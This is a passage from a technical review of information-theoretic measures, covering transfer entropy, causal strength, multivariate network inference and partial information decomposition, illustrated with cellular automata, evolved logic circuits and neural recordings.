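- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

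Transfer entropy fails these tests in the machine whose units copy each other. The second and third postulates together require a strength of 1 bit, but transfer entropy is 0. Janzing and colleagues call the example "somewhat unfair" because no amount of observation could distinguish the two machines, so they add a small chance of copying errors. The recording then contains evidence of the connection, but transfer entropy still gives the wrong strength. It falls as copying becomes more reliable, while causal strength rises. With 10% errors, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits and a causal strength of 0.53 bits. With 1% errors, the values are 0.06 and 0.92 bits.

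A unit that copies a random source with 10% errors receives 0.53 bits of transfer entropy. The same connection gives only 0.21 bits in the other system because there the target's own past already carries information about the source. As with the skipping record that Wibral and colleagues describe, the smaller value correctly measures what an observer learns but not how strongly the source drives the target.

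The measure that Janzing and colleagues propose compares the system with a version in which someone has cut the arrow. The cut end still needs an input, so they feed it random values of X, drawn with their usual frequencies but independently of everything else. For a target Y with direct causes X and Z, the strength of the arrow from X is

C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [p(y|x,z) / Σₓ′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′)].

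Causal strength can be illustrated with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from a patient's decision to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random. Causal strength measures how much that would change who becomes infected.

Causal strength and interventional information flow can disagree. Suppose that Z is a fair coin, X copies Z, and Y is the exclusive-or of X and Z, so Y is always 0. If the experimenter imposes Z, X cannot vary, so the flow from X to Y is 0. If the experimenter instead cuts the arrow from X to Y and feeds in random values, Y becomes a fair coin, and the causal strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prefer the 1-bit answer because Y would not always be 0 without the connection. They do not insist that every reasonable measure satisfy their postulates, and they accept that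 the right measure may depend on its purpose. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) credits causal strength with handling cases where a target's own past predicts it but does not cause it, but objects that causal strength is an average, which hides how the influence differs from one run to the next.

### Flow and transfer in rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko (*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, 2008) accept that transfer entropy does not measure causal effect and argue that researchers need both quantities. They calculated both for rule 54, the cellular automaton whose gliders stood out clearly in the maps of local transfer. The table gives the averages for influence from a cell's left neighbour.

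| Measure | Past steps of the cell included | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 |
| Complete transfer entropy | 16 | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy | 1 | 0.521 |
| Interventional information flow | 1 (imposed) | 0.523 |

The last figure follows from the rule. Under rule 54, a cell changes its value if at least one of its neighbours is 1 and keeps it otherwise. Setting the left-hand neighbour therefore affects the cell only when the right-hand neighbour is 0, which is slightly more than half of the time. In those cases it determines the cell's next value, which amounts to nearly 1 bit, so the average is about half a bit.

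The flow is as strong in the regular background as in the gliders, while transfer entropy almost vanishes in the background. Some background cells repeat 0, 0, 1, 1. When such a cell has just switched from 1 to 0, both its neighbours are 0, so it will stay at 0 for one more step. Setting the left-hand neighbour to 1 would make the cell switch back to 1, so the neighbour has a causal effect. But an observer who knows the cell's last few values can already predict that it will stay at 0, so the neighbour's value adds no information. The cell could not keep up this cycle alone, so the storage depends on causal influence between neighbours.

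Information flow cannot distinguish gliders from their surroundings, because every cell follows the same rule inside and outside a glider. Including the cell's history would not help, because imposing the current values of the cell and its neighbours removes any influence of earlier steps. For Lizier and Prokopenko, information flow describes the fine-grained mechanism, and transfer entropy describes the larger patterns that the mechanism produces.

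Lizier and Prokopenko also show that transfer entropy can be large even when the source variable is not a cause. In rule 54, no cell can affect another two places away within one step, yet the apparent transfer entropy over that distance reached 6 bits at some points. Its map looked much like the map for true neighbours, because a cell two places away is correlated with the cell in between. Complete transfer entropy, which conditions on the true neighbours, was zero. Information flow was also zero, but they had to use their knowledge of the rule to calculate it, because the automaton never produces some of the combinations of values that the formula requires.

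They recommend finding the causes first, by intervening where possible, and then measuring transfer entropy from those causes only, with a long history, to describe the computation. Where nobody can intervene, they suggest complete transfer entropy with a history that contains only the target's directly causal past values. In rule 54 this history is one step long, and the result of 0.521 bits almost equals the flow. The method has to condition on the right set of other causes, which the researcher is still trying to find. It also fails if an important combination never occurs. For example, a short circuit can start a fire where there is flammable material, but a researcher who never observes those two together without some other source of fire cannot infer the link.

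Under this reply, computation can still be described as storage and transfer, but the description has to start from a causal diagram. The rule of a cellular automaton supplies that diagram, whereas researchers studying a brain usually calculate transfer entropy because they do not have one.

### Evolved circuits with known wiring

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) studied how often transfer entropy gets the wiring wrong in circuits that perform a task. They began with the sixteen logic gates with two binary inputs. They assumed fair, independent inputs and an output that does not depend on its own past, and compared the output's entropy with the transfer entropy from each input taken alone.

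| Type of gate | Number of gates | Output entropy (bits) | Transfer from each input (bits) | Missing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Copies or inverts one input | 4 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR and its inverse | 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Transfer entropy is exact for the six gates in which at most one input matters. It misses almost a quarter of the output's entropy for the eight AND-like gates and all of it for the two XOR gates. Critics had already demonstrated this weakness with time series.

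How serious the problem is depends on how many of these gates a working circuit uses. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved small networks of binary neurons joined by two-input gates, using 100 populations for each of two tasks. The motion-detection circuits received signals from two neighbouring sensors at two successive moments, and the task was to distinguish movement in one direction, movement in the other, and no movement. The sound-localisation circuits received a sound at two ears a short time apart, and the task was to identify which of five directions it came from. After 10,000 generations, 98 populations had produced a perfect motion detector and 71 had produced a perfect sound localiser. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then removed each gate in turn and called it essential if performance fell. The motion detectors had 7.9 gates on average, of which 5.2 were essential, and the sound localisers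 had 9.1, of which 7.1 were essential.

They used the values in the table to calculate how much of the information passing through the essential gates transfer entropy would miss. It would miss at least 1.33 bits per motion detector and capture 3.31. For the sound localisers, it would miss at least 2.39 bits and capture 3.95. The error therefore depends on the task, and it can't be calculated this way for a brain area whose gates are unknown.

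Next they studied the circuits as a neuroscientist would study an animal. They recorded all the neurons during every possible trial, calculated the transfer entropy between every pair, and counted any value above zero as a connection. They then compared these connections with a map of the true influences, which they worked out from the wiring and the logic of the gates.

| Average per circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
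|---|---|---|
| True connections found (hits) | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False alarms | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of true connections found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of unconnected pairs reported as connected | 6.4% | 15.0% |

The last row makes the method look better than it is. Each circuit has 16 neurons and so 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's influence on itself. A typical motion detector has only about 19 true connections, so false alarms on a small percentage of the other 237 pairs still outnumber the hits. Of the connections that transfer entropy reported, 54% were false in the motion detectors and 62% in the sound localisers. Raising the threshold above zero reduces false alarms but also loses hits.

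The misses come from gates that hide the contribution of a single input, with XOR the extreme case. Some of the false alarms were connections reported backwards, from a neuron to one that influences it, where the wiring makes influence in that direction impossible. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that a periodic signal can create such accidental correlations. If two neurons repeat the same cycle, the downstream neuron's current value can help predict the upstream neuron's next value.

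The researchers may have added to the false alarms by including only one past step of each neuron, which was too few to separate storage from transfer in elementary cellular automata. Including several past steps would probably let a neuron's own history account for much of its periodic activity. In other respects, the test conditions were more favorable than those of any animal experiment could be. The neurons had no noise, the researchers recorded every one of them, and the trials covered every possible input.

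### Conditioning on the other sources

Calculating transfer entropy one pair at a time is the simplest but most error-prone way to use it. If one neuron drives two others with different delays, the earlier of the two will help to predict the later, even if neither affects the other. The remedy, which Lizier and Prokopenko proposed but did not test, is to add sources one at a time and condition each new source on those already chosen.

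Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues turned this into a four-step procedure in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019). For each target, the algorithm first selects the target's past values that best predict its next value. It then searches the past values of all the other variables, adds the one with the highest conditional transfer entropy, and repeats until no remaining candidate adds a significant amount. Third, it rechecks each chosen source, given all the others, and removes any that have become redundant. Finally, it tests the remaining sources together.

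The best of many useless candidates will often look useful by luck. To guard against this, the algorithm shuffles every candidate many times to produce surrogate data, and after each shuffle it compares the best real candidate with the best shuffled one.

Novelli and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated random networks of 10 to 100 nodes, with an average of three incoming connections per node. Some networks had linear dynamics and others were chaotic. With 10,000 time samples, both precision (the share of reported connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections that the method reports) averaged more than 98%. With 100 samples, recall fell steeply while precision stayed high.

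*Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* (Novelli and Lizier, 2021) found that, in networks of 100 nodes, the pairwise method was less precise with 10,000 samples than with 1,000, especially where neighbours shared many connections. Indirect influences produce small but real transfer entropies, and a longer recording makes more of them statistically significant. The resulting false connections acted as short cuts, and the pairwise maps made the networks' paths look shorter and their clusters tighter than they were. Neuroscientists measure both properties when they compare the brains of patients and healthy people. The multivariate method came close to the true path lengths and clustering. It also did better than the pairwise method on simulated activity in a map of 76 macaque brain regions, although both methods were less accurate there.

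Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator*, extended the multivariate method to spikes. They simulated 50 neurons, each with three excitatory inputs and two inhibitory ones. When the neurons fired fairly independently, the method recovered the connections almost perfectly from 3,000 spikes per target. When they fired in synchrony, inhibitory connections became harder to find, because an inhibitory neuron that fires at the same time as the others seems to excite its target until the analysis conditions on the target's excitatory inputs. In the synchronous networks, the pairwise method found about 60% of the true connections, beyond which the connections it added were mostly false.

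They then applied the method to cultures of rat neurons. The multivariate maps from the last recording days had about 100 to 200 connections, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 in earlier pairwise maps of the same recordings. Nobody knows the true wiring of these cultures, but the connections in the multivariate maps were mostly between nearby electrodes, which is consistent with nearby neurons in a culture being more likely to connect.

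These results answer part of the objection, because multivariate transfer entropy removes most of the false alarms caused by common drivers and relays if the researcher has recorded them. The proof that the inferred network converges to the true one assumes that the recording includes every common cause and that the system's statistics do not change over time. Shorten and colleagues stress that they do not expect the two networks to match outside such conditions.

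Exclusive-or (XOR) also remains a problem. The algorithm chooses its first source by evaluating each candidate alone, and each of two random inputs to an XOR gate gives 0 bits by itself, so the algorithm would never select either of them. Novelli and colleagues argue that noise makes such pure cases unlikely in their simulations, but the evolved circuits had no noise and did use XOR gates.

Novelli and colleagues note that concluding that a connection is absent requires weaker assumptions than concluding that one is present. Researchers can therefore use a recording to rule out most possible connections and then test the rest by intervention.

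### Imposed values and backup components

The measured influence of an intervention depends on which values the experimenter imposes. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of time bins, and its target copies it exactly. The influence is 0.08 bits per bin if the experimenter imposes firing at this natural rate, and 1 bit if the experimenter makes the neuron fire half of the time. Janzing and colleagues call the first factual influence and the second potential influence. They prefer factual influence, partly because estimates of potential influence may depend on events too rare to measure well.

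The result of an intervention can depend on situations that never arise without it. Ay and Polani describe a unit Z with two inputs, X and Y, that always have the same value unless someone intervenes. In one version, Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X when the inputs agree but takes a random value when they differ. Without intervention, the two versions behave identically. When an experimenter holds Y fixed and varies X, the information flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. Both figures are correct about the mechanism, but the difference between them doesn't reflect any difference in how the undisturbed system behaves.

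Other components can also compensate for an intervention. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a sender copies a fair bit onto several wires and a receiver takes the majority value. With five wires, an experimenter can cut any two and the receiver still always gets the right bit, because the other three form a majority whatever arrives on the cut ones. Each wire therefore has a causal strength of 0, while all five together have a strength of 1 bit. Individual strengths can also sum to more than the joint strength. When both inputs of an XOR gate copy the same fair coin, each connection into the gate has a strength of 1 bit, and so do the two together.

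An experiment that disables one component at a time can miss a function that several components share. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, for example, removed gates from the evolved circuits one at a time. If two gates do the same job, removing either one leaves performance perfect, so both count as redundant although the circuit needs one of them. The same ambiguity affects lesions in a simulated microprocessor and ablation in language models. Testing every combination would resolve it, but a circuit with nine gates has 511 combinations to remove, and a network with thousands of units has far too many to try.

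*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strength of an arrow, even when measured correctly, does not distinguish information that a variable generates from information that it inherits from its own causes. If a relay passes the outcome of a fair coin flip from a source to a target without error, the arrow from the relay to the target has a strength of 1 bit, although the relay generated none of that information.

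## Unique, redundant and synergistic information

An experiment can show that one variable influences another without showing how. The target may copy the source's value or combine it with another value. Storage and transfer can be identical in the two cases, so a researcher who measures only these quantities cannot tell copying from combining. Some researchers therefore want to split information into kinds before they interpret the amounts.

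### The same numbers for copying and exclusive-or

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, made the objection with two small systems. One has two series, X and Y, where X is a fair coin tossed at every step. Y's next value is the exclusive-or of the latest values of X and Y, so Y flips when X is 1 and stays the same when X is 0.

Y's next value is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, one from Y's past and one from X's, so neither past alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it. Y's active information storage is therefore 0 bits and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. Both values would be unchanged if Y simply copied X's latest toss.

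James and colleagues argue that no bit flows from X to Y in the exclusive-or system. They say information flows from X to Y only if it is now in Y and its cause "can be solely attributed to X's past". An observer who learned X's history first and then Y's would get nothing from X and the whole bit from Y, so one could argue in the same way that the bit came from Y. They conclude that the bit belongs to neither series alone, and that transfer entropy overestimates the flow.

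In their other system, X and Y are independent series of fair coin flips, and the next value of a third series, Z, is the exclusive-or of their latest values. As with the XOR gates in the evolved circuits, the transfer entropy from each source alone is 0 bits, so here it underestimates influence. Conditional transfer entropy gives 1 bit from each source given the other, so it attributes Z's single bit of entropy to each source. No two of the three series share any information, so a network drawn from pairwise measures would be three unconnected points. James and colleagues suggest using hypergraphs instead, in which one link can join more than two nodes.

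They chose exclusive-or because it is simple, but the problem also occurs in other systems. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) finds the same mixture in Gaussian systems, whose variables are continuous and linearly related.

### Three equations and four unknowns

The problem arises because conditioning on a known variable removes the information that variable already supplies but also adds information available only in combination with it.

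Partial information decomposition (PID) separates these two effects. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information that two sources, S₁ and S₂, give about a target T into four parts, often called atoms. Redundant information R is what each source supplies by itself. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is what only one source supplies. Synergistic information S is available only from both together. The parts have to add up to the ordinary quantities:

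I(S₁;T) = R + U₁

I(S₂;T) = R + U₂

I(S₁,S₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(S₁;T|S₂) = U₁ + S. If S₁ is the source's past, S₂ is the target's past and T is the target's next value, then I(S₁;T|S₂) is the transfer entropy. Transfer entropy is therefore the source's unique information plus the synergy between the source and the target's past. Active information storage is R + U₂, the redundant information plus the unique information from the target's past.

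The table applies this to the two processes with identical storage and transfer. All values are in bits.

| Process | Storage | Transfer | Redundant | Unique to own past | Unique to source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y becomes the exclusive-or of X and Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If no part can be negative, the equations determine these values. Because storage is zero, R and U₂ must both be zero. The information that the source provides alone then equals U₁, which is 1 bit for copying and 0 for exclusive-or, and the synergy is the remainder.

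Most cases are not so simple, because there are three equations and four unknowns. The equations determine the difference S − R, but not S or R separately. One can add the same amount to both R and S, subtract it from both U₁ and U₂, and still satisfy every equation. Fixing the four values requires another rule, usually a redundancy function, which is a formula for calculating R.

### Competing definitions of redundancy

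Suppose a target's next state records two independent fair bits, one from its own past and one from a source. Each gives 1 bit about the next state and together they give 2, so synergy minus redundancy (S − R) is zero. S and R must therefore be equal, but these values allow them to be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

Williams and Beer's function, I_min, looks at each possible value t of the target, finds how much each source says on average about that value, and keeps the smaller amount:

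R = Σ p(t) min[I(T=t;S₁), I(T=t;S₂)].

Each of the two bits gives 1 bit of information about every possible state, so R is 1 bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that I_min does not fully capture redundancy. According to *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025), the objection is that I_min treats sources that give the same amount of information as if they gave the same information. In this example, one source reveals the first half of the state and the other reveals the second half.

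The BROJA measure, named after the initials of its five inventors, defines unique information first. U₁ is the smallest value of I(T;S₁|S₂) among all probability distributions that leave each source's joint distribution with the target unchanged. Under BROJA, the two independent bits have no redundant information.

A third function, I_sx, measures what an observer learns from being told only that at least one of the two sources has its actual value. This rules out one of the four possible states, which raises the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

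| Redundancy function | Redundant | Unique to own past | Unique to source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I_sx | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns sum to the transfer entropy, which is 1 bit in every row. It is entirely synergistic under I_min and entirely unique under BROJA. A common shortcut, which sets R to the smaller of I(S₁;T) and I(S₂;T), agrees with I_min here. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* treats the shortcut as standard for Gaussian variables but warns that for other variables it may give only an upper bound on R.

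The functions also give different results for an example that Williams and Beer used to explain I_min. The target has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. One source shows whether the outcome is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, 0.333 bits of unique information from each source and 0.333 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer attribute the synergy to the fact that only the two sources together can confirm outcome 0. BROJA gives 0.25 bits of redundancy and no synergy.

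With one past step, I_sx divides the transfer entropy into 0.585 unique bits and 0.415 synergistic bits for both copying and exclusive-or. It allows negative parts, so the argument that fixed the values for those two processes no longer applies. The parts of the storage differ between the processes but sum to zero in both. The usual claim that PID separates copying from exclusive-or therefore depends on requiring the parts to be non-negative.

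### Properties that cannot hold together

No better formula will give researchers everything they want. Matthias and colleagues prove that three familiar properties of mutual information cannot all carry over to PID:

- No part is negative.
- A chain rule holds, so that the redundancy about a pair of targets is the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other given the first.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.

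Their proof uses two independent fair coins, S₁ and S₂, as sources. The target is the pair (S₁, X), where X is the exclusive-or of the coins. If an observer learns S₁ first, the sources share no information about it, because S₂ gives none. Once S₁ is known, it can add nothing about X, so the sources share nothing about X either, and the total redundancy is 0. If the observer learns X first, the sources share nothing about it, because neither coin alone gives information about X. But once X is known, each coin determines S₁, so the sources share one bit and the total is 1. The total therefore depends on the order, even though swapping the members of a pair only relabels the target.

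No measure can have every desirable property. I_min and BROJA violate the chain rule, and I_sx produces negative parts. Matthias and colleagues consider invariance under relabelling the hardest property to give up, since a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's weather should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Many researchers want the redundancy between independent sources to be zero when the target only records their values, as it is under BROJA. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three sources, a stronger form of this requirement is incompatible with non-negative parts. Take S₁, S₂ and X as the sources, and let the target record all three. Each source gives 1 bit about a target that has only 2 bits of entropy, so some of the information must overlap. But every pair of sources is independent and determines the whole target, so under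 the requirement no pair shares any information about the target.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, trace the problem to the way PID counts synergy. In this system any two variables determine the third, so PID counts three separate bits of synergy, one for each choice of target, although the system has only 2 bits of entropy. Their explicit formula for two sources meets all the requirements they list, which do not include the chain rule. For more than two sources, they define only unique and synergistic information, not a full decomposition.

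The number of parts also grows quickly with the number of sources. Each part is defined by which groups of sources can supply it. With three sources, for example, one part is the information available either from the first source alone or from the other two together. The only restriction is that if a group can supply a piece of information, so can every larger group that contains it. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give 7,828,352, while the number of equations rises only from 3 to 63. Researchers studying more than a few variables therefore decompose pairs or triplets, calculate only selected parts, or calculate only the net balance of synergy and redundancy.

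*Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) splits transfer entropy into unique, redundant and synergistic parts without using a redundancy function. It calculates the transfer entropy from X to Y while conditioning on different subsets of the other recorded variables. The smallest value is the unique information, the drop from the ordinary transfer entropy to that value is the redundancy, and the rise to the largest value is the synergy. In the three-series system of James and colleagues, this correctly gives 1 bit of synergy. Their two-series system has no other variable to condition on, so the method counts the whole bit as unique. It can find synergy between sources but not between a source and the target's own past.

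### State-dependent transfer and modification

*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) divided transfer entropy into two kinds before James and colleagues wrote their critique. Williams and Beer call the source's unique information state-independent transfer, because the source has this influence whatever state the target is in, and the synergy state-dependent transfer, because the source's effect depends on the target's current state.

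In their example, X copies a random source Y whenever X is 0. When X is 1, it copies Y with probability 1 − d and takes the opposite value with probability d. At d = 0, X always copies Y and all the transfer is state-independent, while at d = 1, X becomes the exclusive-or of its current value and Y, and all the transfer is state-dependent. Someone controlling X by choosing Y can put X into any state without knowing its current value if X always copies Y, but has to check that value first in the exclusive-or case. Williams and Beer prove that a system allows perfect control without knowing its current state if and only if it allows perfect control with state-independent transfer alone.

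They also reanalysed the sleep-apnoea recording that Schreiber had used to compare transfer entropy with delayed mutual information. State-independent transfer between heart rate and breathing was consistent with zero in both directions. If so, delayed mutual information reflected only shared history or input, and transfer entropy reflected only state-dependent influence. They calculated this with I_min, which can give high redundancy and therefore low unique information, so another function might give a different split. They found firmer evidence of state dependence without using a redundancy function. Heart rate influenced breathing most when chest volume was low, less when it was high, and hardly at all in between.

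Synergy can also be used to define information modification, which separable information had measured only roughly. Lizier and colleagues define modified information as the sum of all the parts that no single source can supply, counting the target's own past as a source. These synergistic parts all belong to transfer, because storage is the information that the target's past supplies alone. Modification is therefore the portion of transfer that involves combining sources, not a separate quantity to add to storage and transfer.

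They applied the definition to cellular automata, again with I_min. The table gives averages in bits per cell and step.

| Rule | Behaviour | Available from a single source | Modified | Modified, with only 1 past step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Chaotic | 0.273 | 0.551 | 0.691 |
| 22 | Chaotic | 0.188 | 0.747 | 0.916 |
| 30 | Chaotic | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| 54 | Complex | 0.705 | 0.292 | 0.860 |
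| 110 | Complex | 0.689 | 0.298 | 0.899 |

With 16 past steps, modification dominates in the chaotic rules, while in the complex rules about 70% of the information is available from a single source. With one past step, this contrast disappears, as the gliders did from the maps of transfer entropy.

These averages do not show whether modification happens where gliders collide. That would require local values, and those of I_min are not continuous. For each outcome, I_min uses the less informative source, so when two sources are almost tied, a tiny change in the probabilities switches the source and makes the local values jump. With two nearly equal inputs to an OR gate, the local redundancy of one observation jumps by one bit, between −0.585 and 0.415. I_sx does provide well-behaved local values, but its parts can be negative.

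*Quantifying Information Modification in Developing Neural Networks via Partial Information Decomposition* (Wibral, Finn and colleagues, 2017) applied the same definition to recordings of cultured neurons but used BROJA. They chose it partly because examining each input's relation to the output separately can never reveal whether BROJA synergy is present, which fits the idea that modification is something the inputs do together.

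### Several targets at once

PID has one target, but the parts of a brain or network all change together. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) extends PID to several targets. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) describes how the past of a pair of variables predicts the pair's future. Information can be redundant, unique to variable 1, unique to variable 2 or synergistic in the past, and it can take any of these four forms in the future. That makes 16 parts, which the paper groups into six kinds.

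| In the past ↓ / in the future → | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to 1 | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to 2 | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

"Upward causation" is their term for individual variables determining a joint property of the pair, and "downward causation" is the reverse. Despite these names, the parts describe causes in Pearl's sense only if the probabilities come from intervention and the system meets some further conditions. With probabilities from observation, they describe only prediction.

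Active information storage and transfer entropy are each the sum of four parts. The transfer entropy from variable 1 to variable 2 contains information that moves from 1 to 2, information that 1 keeps while 2 also receives it, and synergistic information that becomes either unique to 2 or redundant between the two. Mediano and colleagues regard only the first as genuine transfer. *DIPHINE* (2026) also treats storage and transfer entropy as sums of such parts, and introduces a neural-network estimator for the 16 parts of the full decomposition.

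These sums overlap, so adding them can count information twice. Suppose that two independent fair bits are both replaced by their exclusive-or. Each variable has a transfer entropy of 1 bit to the other, yet the pair's past gives only 1 bit about its future. Both transfers include the same part, synergy that becomes redundant. Adding the storage of separate units can have the same problem. If two units always agree and flip together 10% of the time, each stores 0.531 bits, but the pair also stores only 0.531 bits.

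Some systems have structure that neither storage nor transfer detects. For example, two fair bits might change at random at each step while their exclusive-or stays the same. The two current values together don't help predict either bit's next value, so every storage and transfer value is 0. But the pair's past gives 1 bit of information about its future, namely whether the two bits match. ΦID classifies this information as synergistic in both the past and the future.

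Mediano and colleagues also applied ΦID to the heart rate and breathing of 40 healthy people watching *Fantasia*. Transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than the reverse. Most of this came from synergy that became unique to the heart, and genuine transfer did not differ significantly between directions. A smaller effect, in which information unique to one variable became redundant, was stronger from heart to breath. Ordinary transfer entropy could not have shown either result.

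The same pattern appeared with two different redundancy functions, which makes it more credible. Choosing a function is still unavoidable, because standard information theory and PID give only 15 equations for the 16 parts, and a "double-redundancy" function has to supply the last one. The framework assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. If unrecorded variables make earlier states matter, some of what appears as transfer or synergy may come from a variable's own longer history, as it did in the cellular automata when only one past step was used. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 16 for two variables to 18 × 18 = 324 for three.

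### Whether transfer should include joint effects

Defenders of transfer entropy reply that conditioning on the target's past is meant to include the joint effects of the source and that past. Schreiber defined transfer entropy by how much the source changes the probabilities of the target's transitions. In the two-series exclusive-or system, X determines whether Y flips at each step, so 1 bit is the correct value under Schreiber's definition. Lizier and colleagues likewise treat the target's past as context for interpreting the source, and count state-dependent transfer as part of transfer. Williams and Beer criticise delayed mutual information for leaving this component out.

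This is a good defence of the two-series case. Intervening on X supports the same conclusion, since changing X's value always changes Y's next value. Someone who sees Y before and after a step can also recover X by checking whether Y flipped. Someone who sees only Y's next value learns nothing about X, just as a message combined by exclusive-or with a random key is unreadable without the key. James and colleagues require the information to be in Y's current state, whereas the defenders allow the receiver to remember Y's previous state. The appropriate requirement depends on whether the part of the system that reads Y has access to that earlier state. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to calling it flow.

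The defence is weaker for the three-series system. Conditional transfer entropy detects the influence, but the amount it credits to each source again depends on the order in which the analyst considers them. Only the total of 1 bit is the same for every order, and it doesn't identify which source is responsible, a question that has no good answer in this system.

The reply also does not explain why copying and exclusive-or should have the same profile. A framework that describes computation as storing, transferring and modifying information has to distinguish the two, and Lizier and colleagues acknowledge this by defining modification as synergy. But modification, unlike storage and transfer, then depends on a disputed redundancy function.

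Researchers can still draw some conclusions without choosing a function. Transfer entropy minus the delayed mutual information between source and target equals synergy minus redundancy, S − R. If no part is negative, the synergy is at least S − R when this difference is positive, and the redundancy is at least R − S when it is negative. For exclusive-or, the difference is 1 bit, which is the entire transfer entropy, so all the transfer must be synergistic. For the target that records two independent bits, the difference is zero, and the measurements don't determine whether there is any synergy.

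## Amounts of information and explanations of function

Even if researchers agreed on a redundancy function, the amounts of information they measured would not distinguish exclusive-or (XOR) from its opposite, XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match. The outputs of the two gates have the same entropy, storage, transfer and synergy, however often each input is 1. Yet an alarm that should sound when two sensors disagree would instead sound when they agree if it used XNOR in place of XOR. Sceptics who argue that amounts of information do not explain function start from cases like this one.

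### Renaming the states

Shannon's formulas contain the probabilities of outcomes but not the outcomes themselves. Suppose someone gives every value x of a variable X a different new name, f(x). Each new name occurs exactly as often as the old value did, so H(f(X)) = H(X). Renaming the values of Y by another one-to-one rule, g, leaves the joint probabilities unchanged too, so

I(f(X);g(Y)) = I(X;Y).

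Active information storage is a mutual information and transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, so relabelling each variable's values one-to-one changes neither, provided the new labels stay the same throughout the recording. Such relabelling also leaves the redundancy functions I_min, BROJA and I_sx unchanged, so splitting the information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts does not remove this invariance.

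Changing the input statistics separates some gates that have identical profiles when the inputs are fair, such as AND and OR. If each input is 1 in 90% of cases, the output of AND has 0.70 bits of entropy and the output of OR has 0.08. But no choice of input statistics separates XOR from XNOR, or AND from its inverse, because the outputs differ only in having 0 and 1 swapped.

The problem grows with the number of states. Suppose a unit receives a random whole number from 0 to 255 and adds 1, turning 255 into 0. The transfer to this unit is 8 bits. Another unit could instead look up each number in a table that lists the same 256 numbers in scrambled order. There are more than 10⁵⁰⁶ such tables, and the transfer is 8 bits for all of them.

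Defenders can reply that a good measure should ignore which state is labelled 0 and which is labelled 1. This is right for signals that stay inside a system, because if a unit swaps 0 and 1 and everything that reads the unit swaps them too, the system behaves exactly as before. But the labels matter where the system acts on the world, such as when a 1 sounds the alarm.

### How much, and about what

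Two systems can also store the same amount of information while doing different things with it. The binary sequence that flips 10% of the time mostly holds its value, and one that flips 90% of the time mostly oscillates. Both store 0.531 bits because they are equally predictable.

Researchers can find out what information is about by using an outside variable. Wibral and colleagues give the example of showing an animal pictures of fruit, which the researcher can describe by colour (red or green) or by shape (apple or pear). Suppose the four combinations appear equally often. A neuron that responds to red fruit and a neuron that responds to apples can each send 1 bit per picture to a target. The first has 1 bit of mutual information with colour and none with shape, and the second has the reverse. But the researcher has to think of colour and shape first, and measures of storage and transfer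 were attractive because they don't require such a choice.

Information about an outside variable has a limit of its own. Let X be the picture, Y the response of one stage of the visual system, and Z the response of a later stage that receives signals only from Y. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

It follows from the chain rule, applied in two orders:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

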